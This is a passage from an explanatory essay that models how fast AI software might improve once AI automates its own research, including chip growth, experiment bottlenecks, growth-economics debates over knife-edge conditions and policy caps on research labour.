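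s = p × q − β

With p = 1 and r = 1.5, β is 0.67. Without a ceiling, the blow-up comes after 4.3 months. If a ceiling binds from the start, it comes after 11 months with q = 0.8 and after 43 months with q = 0.7. At q = 0.67, growth is exponential and there is no blow-up. A loop that would be well above the threshold without a ceiling can therefore take as long to blow up as one just above it. If the ceiling began to bind only later, early growth would be unaffected and the delay would be shorter.

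Historical estimates of r may not reveal such a ceiling. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that the supply of researchers limited progress more, so the historical record contains little evidence of what happens when millions of AI researchers arrive at once. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, there is no explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model either. Some estimates suggest algorithms have improved faster than inputs, in which case we can't tell whether an explosion would occur without also measuring how quickly the ceiling rises.

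The case for a ceiling rests on two features of AI research. Some steps in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to coordinate to avoid duplicating work and to learn from each other's results. Because AI copies can coordinate more easily, Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the ceiling, after which the same problem returns at a higher level.

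The model covers only the effect of adding researchers. Trammell lists other ways automation could speed up research: individual AIs could become more intelligent, they would presumably not leave to found rival companies, and developers might eventually make them more varied in their thinking than a human team. These effects could offset some of the delay. Trammell therefore concludes only that limits to parallel work are one factor in whether and when an explosion happens.

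Trammell suggests an experiment that could narrow this down. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the losses from working in parallel, which p and the ceiling describe, from the growing difficulty of research over time, which β describes.

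### How much growth speeds up over a given range

Since nobody expects software to become infinitely good, the distance to the blow-up is often less informative than the acceleration that takes place before software runs out of room. The growth rate is proportional to S^s, so when software improves by N factors of ten,

the growth rate rises by a factor of 10^(s × N)

Improving software by N factors of ten takes t* × (1 − 10^(−s × N)). For growth to become ten times faster, software must therefore improve by 1/s factors of ten. If p = 1, that is 3 factors of ten at r = 1.5, 11 at r = 1.1 and 101 at r = 1.01.

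Forethought guesses that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over the research. The next table applies the rule to both ends of that range, again with an initial doubling time of one month.

| r | p | Rise in growth rate over 6 factors of ten | Rise in growth rate over 16 factors of ten | Time to improve software a million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 | 1.15 times | 1.4 times | 18.6 months |
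| 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 times | 2.7 times | 16.6 months |
| 1.1 | 1 | 3.5 times | 28 times | 11.4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 2 times | 6.3 times | 14.4 months |
| 1.2 | 1 | 10 times | 460 times | 7.8 months |
| 1.5 | 1 | 100 times | 215,000 times | 4.3 months |

The speed-ups are too high if returns decline as software approaches its limit, as Forethought assumes. Even without that decline, growth at r = 1.01 gets only 15% to 44% faster over the whole range. At r = 1.2, Forethought's median, the speed-up depends heavily on the labour exponent, p. An exponent of 0.3 allows a speed-up of 2 to 6 times, while an exponent of 1 allows at least 10 times.

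Ord argues that a hyperbola can be a good model of AI progress even if progress doesn't follow it to infinity, provided it fits a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives such as an exponential. When s × N is well below 1, a hyperbola is unlikely to meet this condition. The path is still hyperbolic, but an exponential describes it nearly as well over any range that software could plausibly cover.

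Progress can still be very fast in these cases, because its speed depends mostly on the initial growth rate. If the doubling time starts at one month and p = 1, a millionfold improvement takes 18.6 months at r = 1.01, 19.9 months at r = 1 and 21.4 months at r = 0.99.

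## Finding the growth rate when computing power also grows

AI companies keep buying chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Ord treats computing power as constant, assuming it would grow much more slowly than software. This simplification works well when r is far above 1 and the whole process lasts a few months. Near the threshold, growing computing power makes the blow-up happen much sooner, and below the threshold it keeps software growth from fading to zero.

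### Adding chip growth to the equation

Let the stock of chips, C, grow at a constant rate gC, and assume that chips matter only because they run more AI researchers. The growth rate of software is then proportional to C^p × S^s. A 1% rise in C raises g by p per cent and a 1% rise in S changes it by s per cent, so

(dg/dt)/g = p × gC + s × g, which is the same as dg/dt = g × (p × gC + s × g)

If gC is zero, this is the law for a fixed stock of chips. The new term, p × gC, pushes the growth rate up by the same percentage every month, however good the software already is.

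The earlier solutions for S remain useful. Since doubling the chips speeds up the whole path 2^p times, a growing stock works like a clock that keeps speeding up. Every formula for S on a fixed stock still holds if one replaces the time t with

τ = (e^(p × gC × t) − 1)/(p × gC)

With p = 1 and chips doubling every year, one calendar year brings as much software progress as 1.44 years on the original chips. Two calendar years bring as much as 4.3 years on the original chips, and three bring as much as 10.1.

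### Below the threshold, growth settles at a fixed rate

When r is below 1, s is negative and the two terms pull in opposite directions. The push from new chips is constant, while the drag from harder research is proportional to g. Fast growth therefore slows down and slow growth speeds up until the terms cancel, at

g∞ = p × gC/|s| = r × gC/(1 − r)

In this sense, growth below the threshold slows towards a fixed exponential rate, but only while the stock of chips keeps growing exponentially. The labour exponent p cancels out of the limit because |s| equals p(1 − r)/r.

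Written in terms of the limit, the equation is

dg/dt = p × gC × g × (1 − g/g∞)

Biologists know this as the logistic equation, and use it for a population that multiplies until it fills its habitat. As before, the solution is simpler for 1/g:

1/g(t) = 1/g∞ + (1/g0 − 1/g∞) × e^(−p × gC × t)

The labour exponent p affects how soon growth settles, but not the final growth rate. With p = 1, the gap between 1/g and its final value halves each time the chips double. With p = 0.3, halving the gap takes more than three doublings.

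The limit is also the sum of a series of feedback rounds. In steady growth, software grows r times as fast as research effort, a ratio that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, treat as an equivalent definition of r. New chips alone would therefore make software grow at r × gC. But better software adds to research effort too, and this extra growth of r × gC produces a further r² × gC of software growth. The next round adds r³ × gC, and so on:

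gC × (r + r² + r³ + …) = r × gC/(1 − r)

For r = 0.7, the rounds contribute 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and ever smaller multiples of gC, which add up to 2.33 times gC. When r is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink and the series has no finite sum. A feedback loop can also be so weak that nobody notices it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier, which technically started one in photocopier research that died out almost instantly.

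| r | Limiting growth rate of software | Limiting growth rate of all AI research labour, C × S | Software doublings a year if chips double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 × gC | 2 × gC | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 × gC | 3.3 × gC | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 9 × gC | 10 × gC | 15.4 |

The limit is sensitive to r near the threshold. At r = 0.95 it is 19 times the growth rate of chips, and at r = 0.99 it is 99 times. An error of 0.1 in r can therefore change the predicted long-run rate severalfold.

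### A worked example

In this example, r = 0.7, p = 1, chips double every year, and software starts at 12 doublings a year. The growth rate g approaches 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 doublings a year, so 1/g rises from 0.083 toward 0.429. Half of that gap closes in the first year, which brings 1/g to 0.256 and the growth rate to 3.9 doublings a year. The table compares this path with the one for a fixed stock of chips.

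| Time since the start | Doublings a year, growing chips | Doublings a year, fixed chips | Total doublings, growing chips | Total doublings, fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 3.9 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| 3 years | 2.6 | 1.0 | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| Long run | 2.3 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

Most of the slowdown happens in the first year on either path, and the extra chips add only one doubling of software by then. After three years, software is about 4,600 times better than at the start with a growing supply of chips and about 310 times better with a fixed supply. The company with the growing supply also has eight times as many chips.

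Growth can also speed up for a while when r is below the threshold. If r is 0.9 and software starts at 6 doublings a year, the same chip growth raises the rate to 7.2 after one year and 8 after two, and the rate approaches a limit of 9. With the feedback loop alone, growth would slow, so the acceleration comes entirely from the growth in chips.

The pace of the approach depends only on the product p × gC, so faster chip growth can make up for a lower labour exponent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of compute growth and the verification of limits on AI, has computing power doubling every six months and a research exponent (p) of 1/2. Research capacity then doubles once a year, as in the worked example. The limit on software growth is higher, however, because it depends on gC but not on p. With r = 0.7, software growth would settle at 4.7 doublings a year instead of 2.3.

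If computing power stops growing, software growth starts to slow again. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital, the size of the economy and politics as possible constraints on growth in computing power. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### At and above the threshold

At r = 1, s is zero and nothing offsets the push from new chips, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

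g(t) = g0 × e^(p × gC × t), and S(t) = S0 × e^(g0 × τ)

Since τ is an exponential function of time, S grows as an exponential of an exponential, or double-exponentially. Ord also obtains double-exponential growth from a different equation. If p = 1, software starts at 12 doublings a year and chips double yearly, the growth rate is 24 doublings a year after one year and 48 after two. Software doubles 17 times in the first year and 52 times in the first two, compared with 12 and 24 times on fixed chips. S remains finite at every date, but the steady exponential growth usually associated with r = 1 requires a fixed stock of chips.

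Above the threshold, both terms push the growth rate up. On fixed chips the blow-up comes at 1/(s × g0). Setting τ equal to that value and solving for t gives

t* = ln(1 + p × gC/(s × g0))/(p × gC)

The next table uses p = 1 and an initial doubling time for software of one month.

| r | Blow-up, fixed chips | Blow-up, chips double every year | Blow-up, chips double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
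| 1.01 | 12.1 years | 3.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.1 | 15.9 months | 11.3 months | 9.5 months |
| 1.5 | 4.3 months | 3.9 months | 3.6 months |

New chips make little difference at r = 1.5, because the path reaches infinity before many of them arrive. At r = 1.01, they cut the time to infinity by almost three quarters. Chips add more to the acceleration than the software loop does until g reaches r × gC/(r − 1). With computing power doubling every year and r = 1.01, that is 101 software doublings a year, far above the starting rate of 12. The path reaches infinity because of the software loop, but chips provide nearly all of the early acceleration.

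A lower labour exponent delays the blow-up, but chip growth still shortens the time until it happens by the same proportion. With r = 1.1 and p = 0.3, chip growth cuts that time from 53 months to 38, or by 29%, the same percentage as with p = 1.

### When chips also run experiments

The formulas so far leave out experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to an explosion on fixed hardware.

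The simplest way to include experiments is a second exponent, x, for how strongly the pace of progress responds to the computing power they use. If 1% more of it raises the pace by x per cent, (p + x) × gC replaces p × gC in every formula. The limit below the threshold becomes

g∞ = (p + x) × gC/(β − p)

With r = 0.7 and p = x = 0.5, software growth settles at 4.7 times the growth rate of chips. This is twice the earlier figure because chip growth adds computing power for both thinking and testing.

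The threshold for fixed chips is still p/β = 1, as long as better software doesn't reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forecasters can overestimate r from historical data if they ignore the growth in experiments. In the example, where β is 0.71, software would have grown 1.4 times as fast as researchers and experiments in a period when both grew at the same rate. A forecaster who credited all the progress to researchers would get r = 1.4 and predict an explosion. On fixed chips the true value is 0.7, so growth would slow.

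Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so they may count gains that came from chips, or depended on them, as software progress. One of their examples is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools around it, which biases them in the opposite direction.

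If better software reduced the computing power needed for experiments in the same proportion as it reduced the computing power needed to run AI researchers, x would also count towards the feedback loop. The acceleration exponent would be p + x − β, which is 0.29 in the example, and software could explode on fixed chips after all. Much therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-only explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, but they don't know whether experiments do need it. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in very large models, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and may get better at it.

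*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Under its baseline model, the data indicate that computing power and research labour are substitutes, so more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Under a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the leading AI systems, they indicate the opposite. These results can't settle the question, because they cover only four companies and depend heavily on this one modelling choice.

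In the extreme case, more thinking can't replace experiments, and the number of experiments grows only as fast as the supply of chips. Once experiments are the scarce input, extra AI researchers add nothing, and software growth settles at r × gC for any value of r. Here r measures returns to experiments. Growth settles in the same way when the researchers are human and their number grows at a rate set outside the model. If r = 1.5 and chips double every year, software would settle at 1.5 doublings a year and never explode.

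Cunningham and colleagues describe a test that gives some direct evidence of how much extra AI labour helps. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The result for the agents comes from a single run on one task. If the pattern is general, though, p is much lower for large amounts of AI labour than for small ones, and chips used only to run more agents add little.

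### When AI progress pays for the chips

In all these cases, gC comes from outside the model. In practice, better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, and it can also help design chips. Davidson and colleagues' multi-sector model, which they call an innovation network, includes both kinds of feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues give a test for whether all the loops together produce an explosion. For each pair of quantities that build up over time, such as software and chips, the test uses the percentage by which a 1% rise in the first raises the amount added to the second each month. These percentages form a square table, or matrix. Growth is explosive only if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that summarises the strength of all the loops, exceeds 1. With software alone, the table has one entry, 1 + s, and the test reduces to r > 1.

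A case with only software and chips can be worked out by hand. Let a 1% rise in AI labour raise spending on new chips by y per cent. If AI labour grew at a steady rate n, software would grow at r × n and chips at y × n. But the growth rate of AI labour is the sum of the two, so

n = (r + y) × n

Steady growth is possible only if r + y = 1. If the sum is larger, growth accelerates until it becomes infinite, and if it is smaller, growth fades. With r = 0.7, steady growth requires y = 0.3, which means that a 10% rise in AI labour would have to raise spending on chips by about 3%. Software growth that would fade on fixed chips can therefore accelerate once its results pay for more hardware.

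Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, within six years. Because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, it doesn't forecast when an explosion will happen. Tasks that AI can't yet do need not prevent a singularity if automation spreads to them fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

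The loop through spending seems weak across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The loop is stronger inside AI companies, since their revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors rather than customers still finance most of their spending. Investors could cut that funding well before the technology stopped improving, or raise it in anticipation of progress that hasn't happened yet.

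### Forethought's odds for three loops

In its 2025 note on whether automated AI research would accelerate, Forethought splits hardware feedback into two loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and the machines that make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories. As in the example with r + y, the loops' returns add up, and progress accelerates if their sum exceeds 1.

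| Loops | Returns to doubling the inputs | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | robustly above 1 | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | sum of the two | about 75% |
| All three | sum of the three | about 90% |

These odds leave out regulation and other human decisions that might slow progress, and Forethought presents them as very rough. The figure for chip technology starts from past returns of about 5 to all research inputs. Attributing 60% of those inputs to human thinking reduces it to 3. Forethought then doubles it to 6, because better chips also allow more capable AI, and lowers it to perhaps 4, because the easy improvements are made first. It lowers the figure again because experts warn that current chip designs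 are approaching physical limits. Some evidence supports the original 5, but several of the later steps are guesses.

In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives returns of 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises the returns above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower them, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would be about 82% for the first two loops and about 96% for all three. Forethought's figures of 75% and 90% are lower because the loops are linked. For example, if extra intelligence turns out to help research very little, all three loops are weaker. These odds cover only whether progress would accelerate, not how soon. Factories take years to build, so the loop most likely to accelerate may also be the slowest to start.

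### Bottlenecks and the strength of the loop in 2026

A loop that is strong enough today can weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold it back: human labour, chips for experiments, chips for running AI researchers, training data, and chips for training. A shortage of one input matters less if the others can substitute for it. For instance, if AI agents lack research judgment, extra chips for running them become less useful unless the human staff who supply that judgment also grow in number.

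Training chips may be a bottleneck because some software improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of initial training improves about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a software advance is useless until training runs are big enough for it. Better software then stops helping if training compute stops growing, and even if compute keeps growing, capability can grow at most twice as fast as compute in percentage terms. But researchers may have favoured methods that work at large scale because they expected more chips. AI working with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods.

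Uneven AI skills can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If two steps of training each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if that step eventually needed no computing power. Progress could accelerate while AI improved that step and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other one.

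One estimate of how strongly AI now speeds up its own software progress uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For AI to supply the next tripling of research effort by itself, each point would have to raise that effort by roughly 15%.

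Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores 16 points above the model Anthropic had when it launched its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of 9% per point, which gives the loop about 60% of the strength it needed to sustain acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but that the gain per point was rising. By the same arithmetic as the series of feedback rounds, a loop of that strength would still more than double the long-run growth from outside inputs.

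Both numbers in the comparison are uncertain. Another estimate they cite is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled, the required gain would fall to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be strong enough. However, the fourfold productivity gain is probably too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is only 4% per point, which is too little under either estimate of software progress.

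## Judging whether growth can sit exactly at the threshold

Several estimates of r are close to 1, but with a fixed stock of chips, growth stays exponential only if r is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, meaning that any deviation from the required value changes the long-run behaviour. They have argued about such conditions for decades because early theories of endogenous growth (growth that arises inside the economy) depended on them.

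### The objection in growth economics

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, researchers build on everything already known, and the growth rate of knowledge depends only on the number of researchers. This means that β = 0 in the law for the production of ideas, so the knowledge added each year is proportional to the existing stock raised to a power of exactly one.

Suppose a fixed number of researchers initially makes knowledge grow by 2% a year. Growth stays at 2% only if β is zero, because 1/g starts at 50 years and changes by β every year, by the same algebra as for the software loop. If β is 0.5, then after a century 1/g is 100 years and growth has halved to 1%. If β is −0.5, 1/g reaches zero after a century and knowledge becomes infinite.

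Robert Solow made the best-known objection in 1994, against an earlier group of models in which growth came from accumulating capital and the returns to capital had to be exactly constant. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, quote his remark that anyone counting on such luck would have to "believe in the tooth fairy". Charles Jones and others later extended the criticism to models like Romer's.

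An exponent of one is easier to defend in manufacturing than in research. A company that builds a second factory with the same machines and number of workers can expect twice the output, but researchers can't expect twice as many discoveries from duplicating the stock of knowledge.

Jones's 1995 alternative allows any positive β, which puts the exponent on existing knowledge below one, and relies on a growing number of researchers to sustain growth. The evidence since then favours a positive β. Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that American productivity growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s while research effort has risen many times over. This implies a β of about 3 if p = 1. For computer chips, β is about 0.2. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as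 much research effort as in the early 1970s.

### Why steady growth in the past does not imply r = 1

A straight line on a logarithmic chart of past software progress doesn't show that r is 1. As in Jones's model, if factors outside the loop make research effort grow at a steady rate gE, software growth settles at r × gE for any positive r. In Jones's two examples, with p = 1, r is about 5 for chips and about a third for the American economy, yet both had decades of fairly steady growth because research effort kept rising.

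Growth settles quickly when effort rises fast. If p = 1 and effort triples every year, as in the estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between 1/g and its final value shrinks by two thirds a year. Whatever r is, growth would be nearly steady after a few years of this.

The difference appears when AI takes over the research and the stock of chips stops growing. The next table shows three imaginary fields in which software has doubled once a year for a long time, assuming p = 1 and no jump in research effort when AI takes over.

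| r | Research effort before the takeover | Software doublings a year before | Software doublings a year, two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | doubled every six months | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | doubled every year | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | doubled every two years | 1 | 3.3, and infinite after 2.9 years |

The software data look the same in these fields. Only the growth of research effort distinguishes them, so any estimate of r needs data on both software and research effort over time.

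### Whether every theory of steady growth needs an exact condition

Jones's model allows β to take any positive value, but it still has a knife-edge condition because it assumes that the population grows exponentially. This requires the number of people added each year to be proportional to the number alive, so the exponent of one is now in the equation for people instead of the equation for ideas. Jakub Growiec generalised this point in a 2007 paper, arguing that any model of steady exponential growth must contain an exact condition somewhere, and that a tiny change to the right parameter will always overturn its long-run predictions.

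Jones has two answers. One is that population growth is a historical fact, so economists can take it as given and work out its implications. The other is that reproduction, unlike the accumulation of ideas or capital, is inherently proportional to population size. Some bacteria, for example, can double every twenty minutes while nutrients last.

The second answer explains why an exponent of one is natural for cells, but it fits human history less well. Ord cites work by Michael Kremer, who found that over the very long run the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to the population's size. More recently, fertility has fallen. Dalgaard and Kreiner cite projections that the G7 countries would have about as many people in 2050 as in 1998. Population may have grown at a steady rate for a few generations between the period of accelerating growth and the period of slowing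 growth.

Jones's accounting suggests that growth can look steady without any of these conditions holding exactly. American income per person has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, but population growth explains only about 20% of the growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, better allocation of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people doing research. None of these trends can continue forever, and Jones expects growth to slow if nothing replaces them.

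In models of software growth, chips play the role of people. Below the threshold, software grows steadily only if the stock of chips grows exponentially. If companies added the same number of chips every month, software growth would fade. AIs can copy themselves in proportion to their number, as cells can, but each copy needs a chip to run on. The natural source of an exponent of one would therefore be machines that build more machines, which a software loop on fixed chips excludes by definition.

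Jones also considers whether making researchers better could substitute for adding more of them, which is close to what the software loop does. In a model that Robert Lucas published in 1988, people's skills can grow exponentially, but only if someone with twice the skills learns exactly twice as much per hour. Jones sees essentially no evidence for this. If skills raise learning less than proportionally, more time in school makes people more skilled but produces no permanent growth. The feedback is much stronger in AI software than in schooling because improvements pass to every copy at once, but nothing in the way AI systems improve makes it exactly proportional.

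### Several kinds of research

Some economists replied to Jones with models that separate research that improves existing products from research that creates new ones. In these models, a country that puts more of its workers into research can permanently grow faster, without the scale effect that Jones criticised.

In *Growth and scale effects* (2002), the economist Chol-Won Li showed that this result depends on ignoring how each kind of research helps the other. Li's model has four exponents, one for the effect of each kind of knowledge on each kind of research. Steady growth then gives two equations for two unknown growth rates. These normally have a single solution, which depends only on population growth and the exponents, so moving more workers into research doesn't change long-run growth. Moving workers can change it only if the two equations are the same, which requires two exact equalities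 among the exponents.

Technology usually improves in more than two ways. A computer can get a faster processor, more memory or a better screen. Li finds that with k kinds of research, at least k exact equalities have to hold.

Part of this result carries over to software. If r is below 1 and the stock of chips grows steadily, a company that devotes twice the share of its chips to AI research has better software at every date, but its software grows at the same long-run rate.

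With a fixed stock of chips, the number of conditions for steady growth doesn't rise with the number of ways AI companies make progress. In Li's equations, labour growth is set outside the model, so the equations have to be consistent with that growth as well as with each other. When nothing grows from outside, steady growth requires only one condition, which is that all the feedbacks together balance the rising difficulty. The balance still has to be exact, and it involves more quantities when there are more ways to make progress.

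### A growth rate that levels off

Dalgaard and Kreiner argue that the knife edge comes from the power law, which economists chose for mathematical convenience. With a power law, the growth rate of knowledge either falls to zero or rises to infinity as knowledge accumulates, unless the exponent has exactly the right value. With other functions, the growth rate can fall or rise for a long time and then level off above zero, which makes long-run growth exponential if the number of researchers is fixed.

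For example, suppose software improves by (2% + 10%/S) a month, where S is the level of the software and starts at 1. Growth begins at 12% a month, drops to 3% when software is ten times better, and is 2.1% when it is a hundred times better. Changing the 2% to 1.9% only lowers long-run growth from 2% to 1.9% a month.

In Dalgaard and Kreiner's example, long-run growth depends on how easily existing knowledge can substitute for researchers in producing new ideas. If substitution is easy (an elasticity above one), growth slows towards a positive rate that does not depend on population. If it is hard (an elasticity below one), growth stops unless the population expands. The usual power law assumes an elasticity of exactly one, so economists who object to exact values also rely on an exact value when they use it.

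This is a good reply to the claim that steady growth is mathematically peculiar, but it gives little reason to expect steady growth in software. Dalgaard and Kreiner ask why a new piece of information would ever be completely useless for finding more, but growth can fade even if new information always helps. With β = 0.5, every improvement in software makes later research more productive, but by an amount that shrinks towards zero, and growth still fades if the number of researchers is fixed.

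Their example also changes when AI supplies the labour. Their function yields exactly twice as many ideas when knowledge and labour both double. AI labour doubles whenever software does, so the growth rate stays constant for every elasticity. But a constant growth rate still depends on an exact condition, the doubling property, which is r = 1 in the special case of the power law.

### Peretto's models and the problem of too many products

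A second answer to Jones came from models in which a growing population spreads its research over a growing number of products. Research effort per product stays constant, and so does the growth rate. Most of these models still need the exponent on knowledge about each product to be exactly one. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, thinks Pietro Peretto's 2018 model and a later one by Massari and Peretto avoid this knife-edge condition.

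Trammell objects to them on other grounds. In almost all models of this kind, a constant number of researchers per product makes each product improve exponentially. If the same researchers worked on fewer products, each product would improve faster. The models also allow a large enough quantity of the remaining products to make up for the lost variety. A country could therefore produce unlimited wealth in almost no time by rapidly narrowing its range of products. Any country or large company could have tried this long ago, so the result is hard to believe. Trammell thinks Peretto's way of avoiding the knife edge makes this problem worse.

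These models offer little support for steady growth in software in particular. In them, research spreads across products because each innovator needs a monopoly on something new to recover the cost of developing it. An AI company directing millions of AI researchers has no such need and can have them all work on the same software. Peretto's 2018 model gives hyperbolic growth for most parameter values when the number of products is fixed, even if total research effort is constant. Trammell draws the same implication for automated researchers who coordinate well, although he doubts that past growth was so wasteful.

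He finds it more plausible that there is a maximum rate at which anyone can improve a given product, however many researchers work on it. Alwyn Young's 1998 model comes close to this, because the effect of adding researchers diminishes very rapidly.

With a maximum growth rate, a loop well above the threshold would eventually grow exponentially. Take r = 1.5 and p = 1, with software doubling once a month at the start, and suppose it can never double more than once a week. Growth accelerates for 3.3 months, until software is about 80 times better, and then software doubles every week. A slightly different r would change when this happens but not the steady growth afterwards. This is the most useful reply from growth economics for software, because it replaces an exact value with a limit that could have a physical cause, such as the time it takes to run an experiment.

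### How near to 1 is near enough

The economist Jonathan Temple argued in 2003 that people make too much of what growth models predict for the infinite future. A theory can be useful for the next few decades even if it predicts steady growth forever only when its assumptions hold exactly. On this view, the important question is how far r can be from 1 before anyone would notice growth speeding up or slowing down.

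The answer depends on how much software improves over the period, because the growth rate is proportional to S^s. In the next table, growth counts as steady if its rate changes by no more than a factor of 1.2. The last column uses Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to efficiency research and treats its uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Improvement in software | Values of r that keep growth steady, if p = 1 | Chance that r is in this range |
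|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.79 to 1.36 | 46% |
| 10 times | 0.93 to 1.09 | 14% |
| 1,000 times | 0.974 to 1.027 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.987 to 1.013 | 2% |

Temple's defence works better for national economies than for software. At 2% a year, American income per person rose about twentyfold in 150 years. Software that doubles every month improves twentyfold in a little over four months. So a deviation from the threshold that would have been hard to see in 150 years of economic history could show up within a year or two of automated research.

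A low labour exponent widens the range. With p = 0.3, growth stays steady over a millionfold improvement if r is between 0.96 and 1.05. That range is still narrow compared with the uncertainty in r.

Ord questions the reasoning behind such probabilities. The chance of hitting exactly 1 is zero only if one assumes a power law and then draws its exponent from a smooth range of values. He thinks the result depends mostly on assuming the power law. If a forecaster gives some probability to a completely different equation, behaviour that looked infinitely unlikely may have a reasonable chance. Ord makes this point about growth slightly faster than exponential, but it applies to exponential growth too. Someone who sees a one in ten chance that a maximum rate of improvement exists should give at least some weight to steady growth.

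Even with this argument, Ord considers the range of suitable equations narrow, and he notes that duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of it. The argument therefore needs a specific mechanism that would keep growth steady.

Growth can also be nearly exponential for a while without any coincidence. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually as software approaches its physical limits, so if r starts above 1, it has to pass through 1 as it falls.

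### Steering growth by policy

Li ends by asking whether economic incentives could push research towards the exact values that steady growth requires. For AI companies, the most obvious incentive pushes away from those values, because fast progress attracts money for more chips and disappointing progress makes money harder to raise.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that r is very unlikely to be exactly 1, but suggest that governments and companies could keep growth near the threshold by slowing AI research when progress seems too fast and removing the barriers when it seems too slow. They compare this with COVID. Forecasters had expected the number of people each patient infected to stay either above 1, so that the disease quickly overwhelmed hospitals, or below 1, so that it disappeared. In many countries the number stayed around 1 for long periods, because governments imposed restrictions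 when cases rose and people abandoned them when cases fell.

In the feedback equation, the growth rate is proportional to C^p × S^s. To keep it constant as software improves, companies would have to change the stock of chips running AI researchers in proportion to S^(1/r − 1). The labour exponent cancels out. With r = 1.5, they would have to cut that stock by 21% each time software doubled. The cut would be 37% with r = 3 and 6% with r = 1.1. With r = 0.7, they would have to add 35% per doubling to stop growth from slowing.

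COVID infections fall during a lockdown, but software doesn't get worse when research slows down, so these cuts accumulate and each relaxation would be more dangerous than the last. Suppose r = 1.5, p = 1 and software starts by doubling once a month. Without restrictions, the growth rate doubles in 2.2 months. A government could bring it back to its starting value by halving the research chips, but it would have to halve them again 2.2 months later. After five such cuts, less than a year after the start, one chip in 32 would still be running AI researchers. If the government then lifted the restrictions, software would improve 32 times as fast as it did at the beginning.

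A rule about total AI research labour would be easier to keep stable than a rule about chips. If regulators capped the growth rate of that labour at gE, and labour grew as fast as the cap allowed, software growth would settle at r × gE from above or below, as it did when the researchers were human. Suppose the permitted labour doubles every six months. Software then doubles every four months if r is 1.5 and every three months if r is 2. Regulators could prevent an explosion without knowing r, but they would need it to predict the exact pace. They would also need a measure of research labour that reflects how smart the AIs are as well as how many there are, which is as hard as measuring S.

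A direct speed limit has a similar effect. Ord lists a limit on the monthly increase in capability as one possible restriction on AI that improves itself. If the limit is a fixed percentage, any loop strong enough to reach it grows exponentially at the permitted rate.

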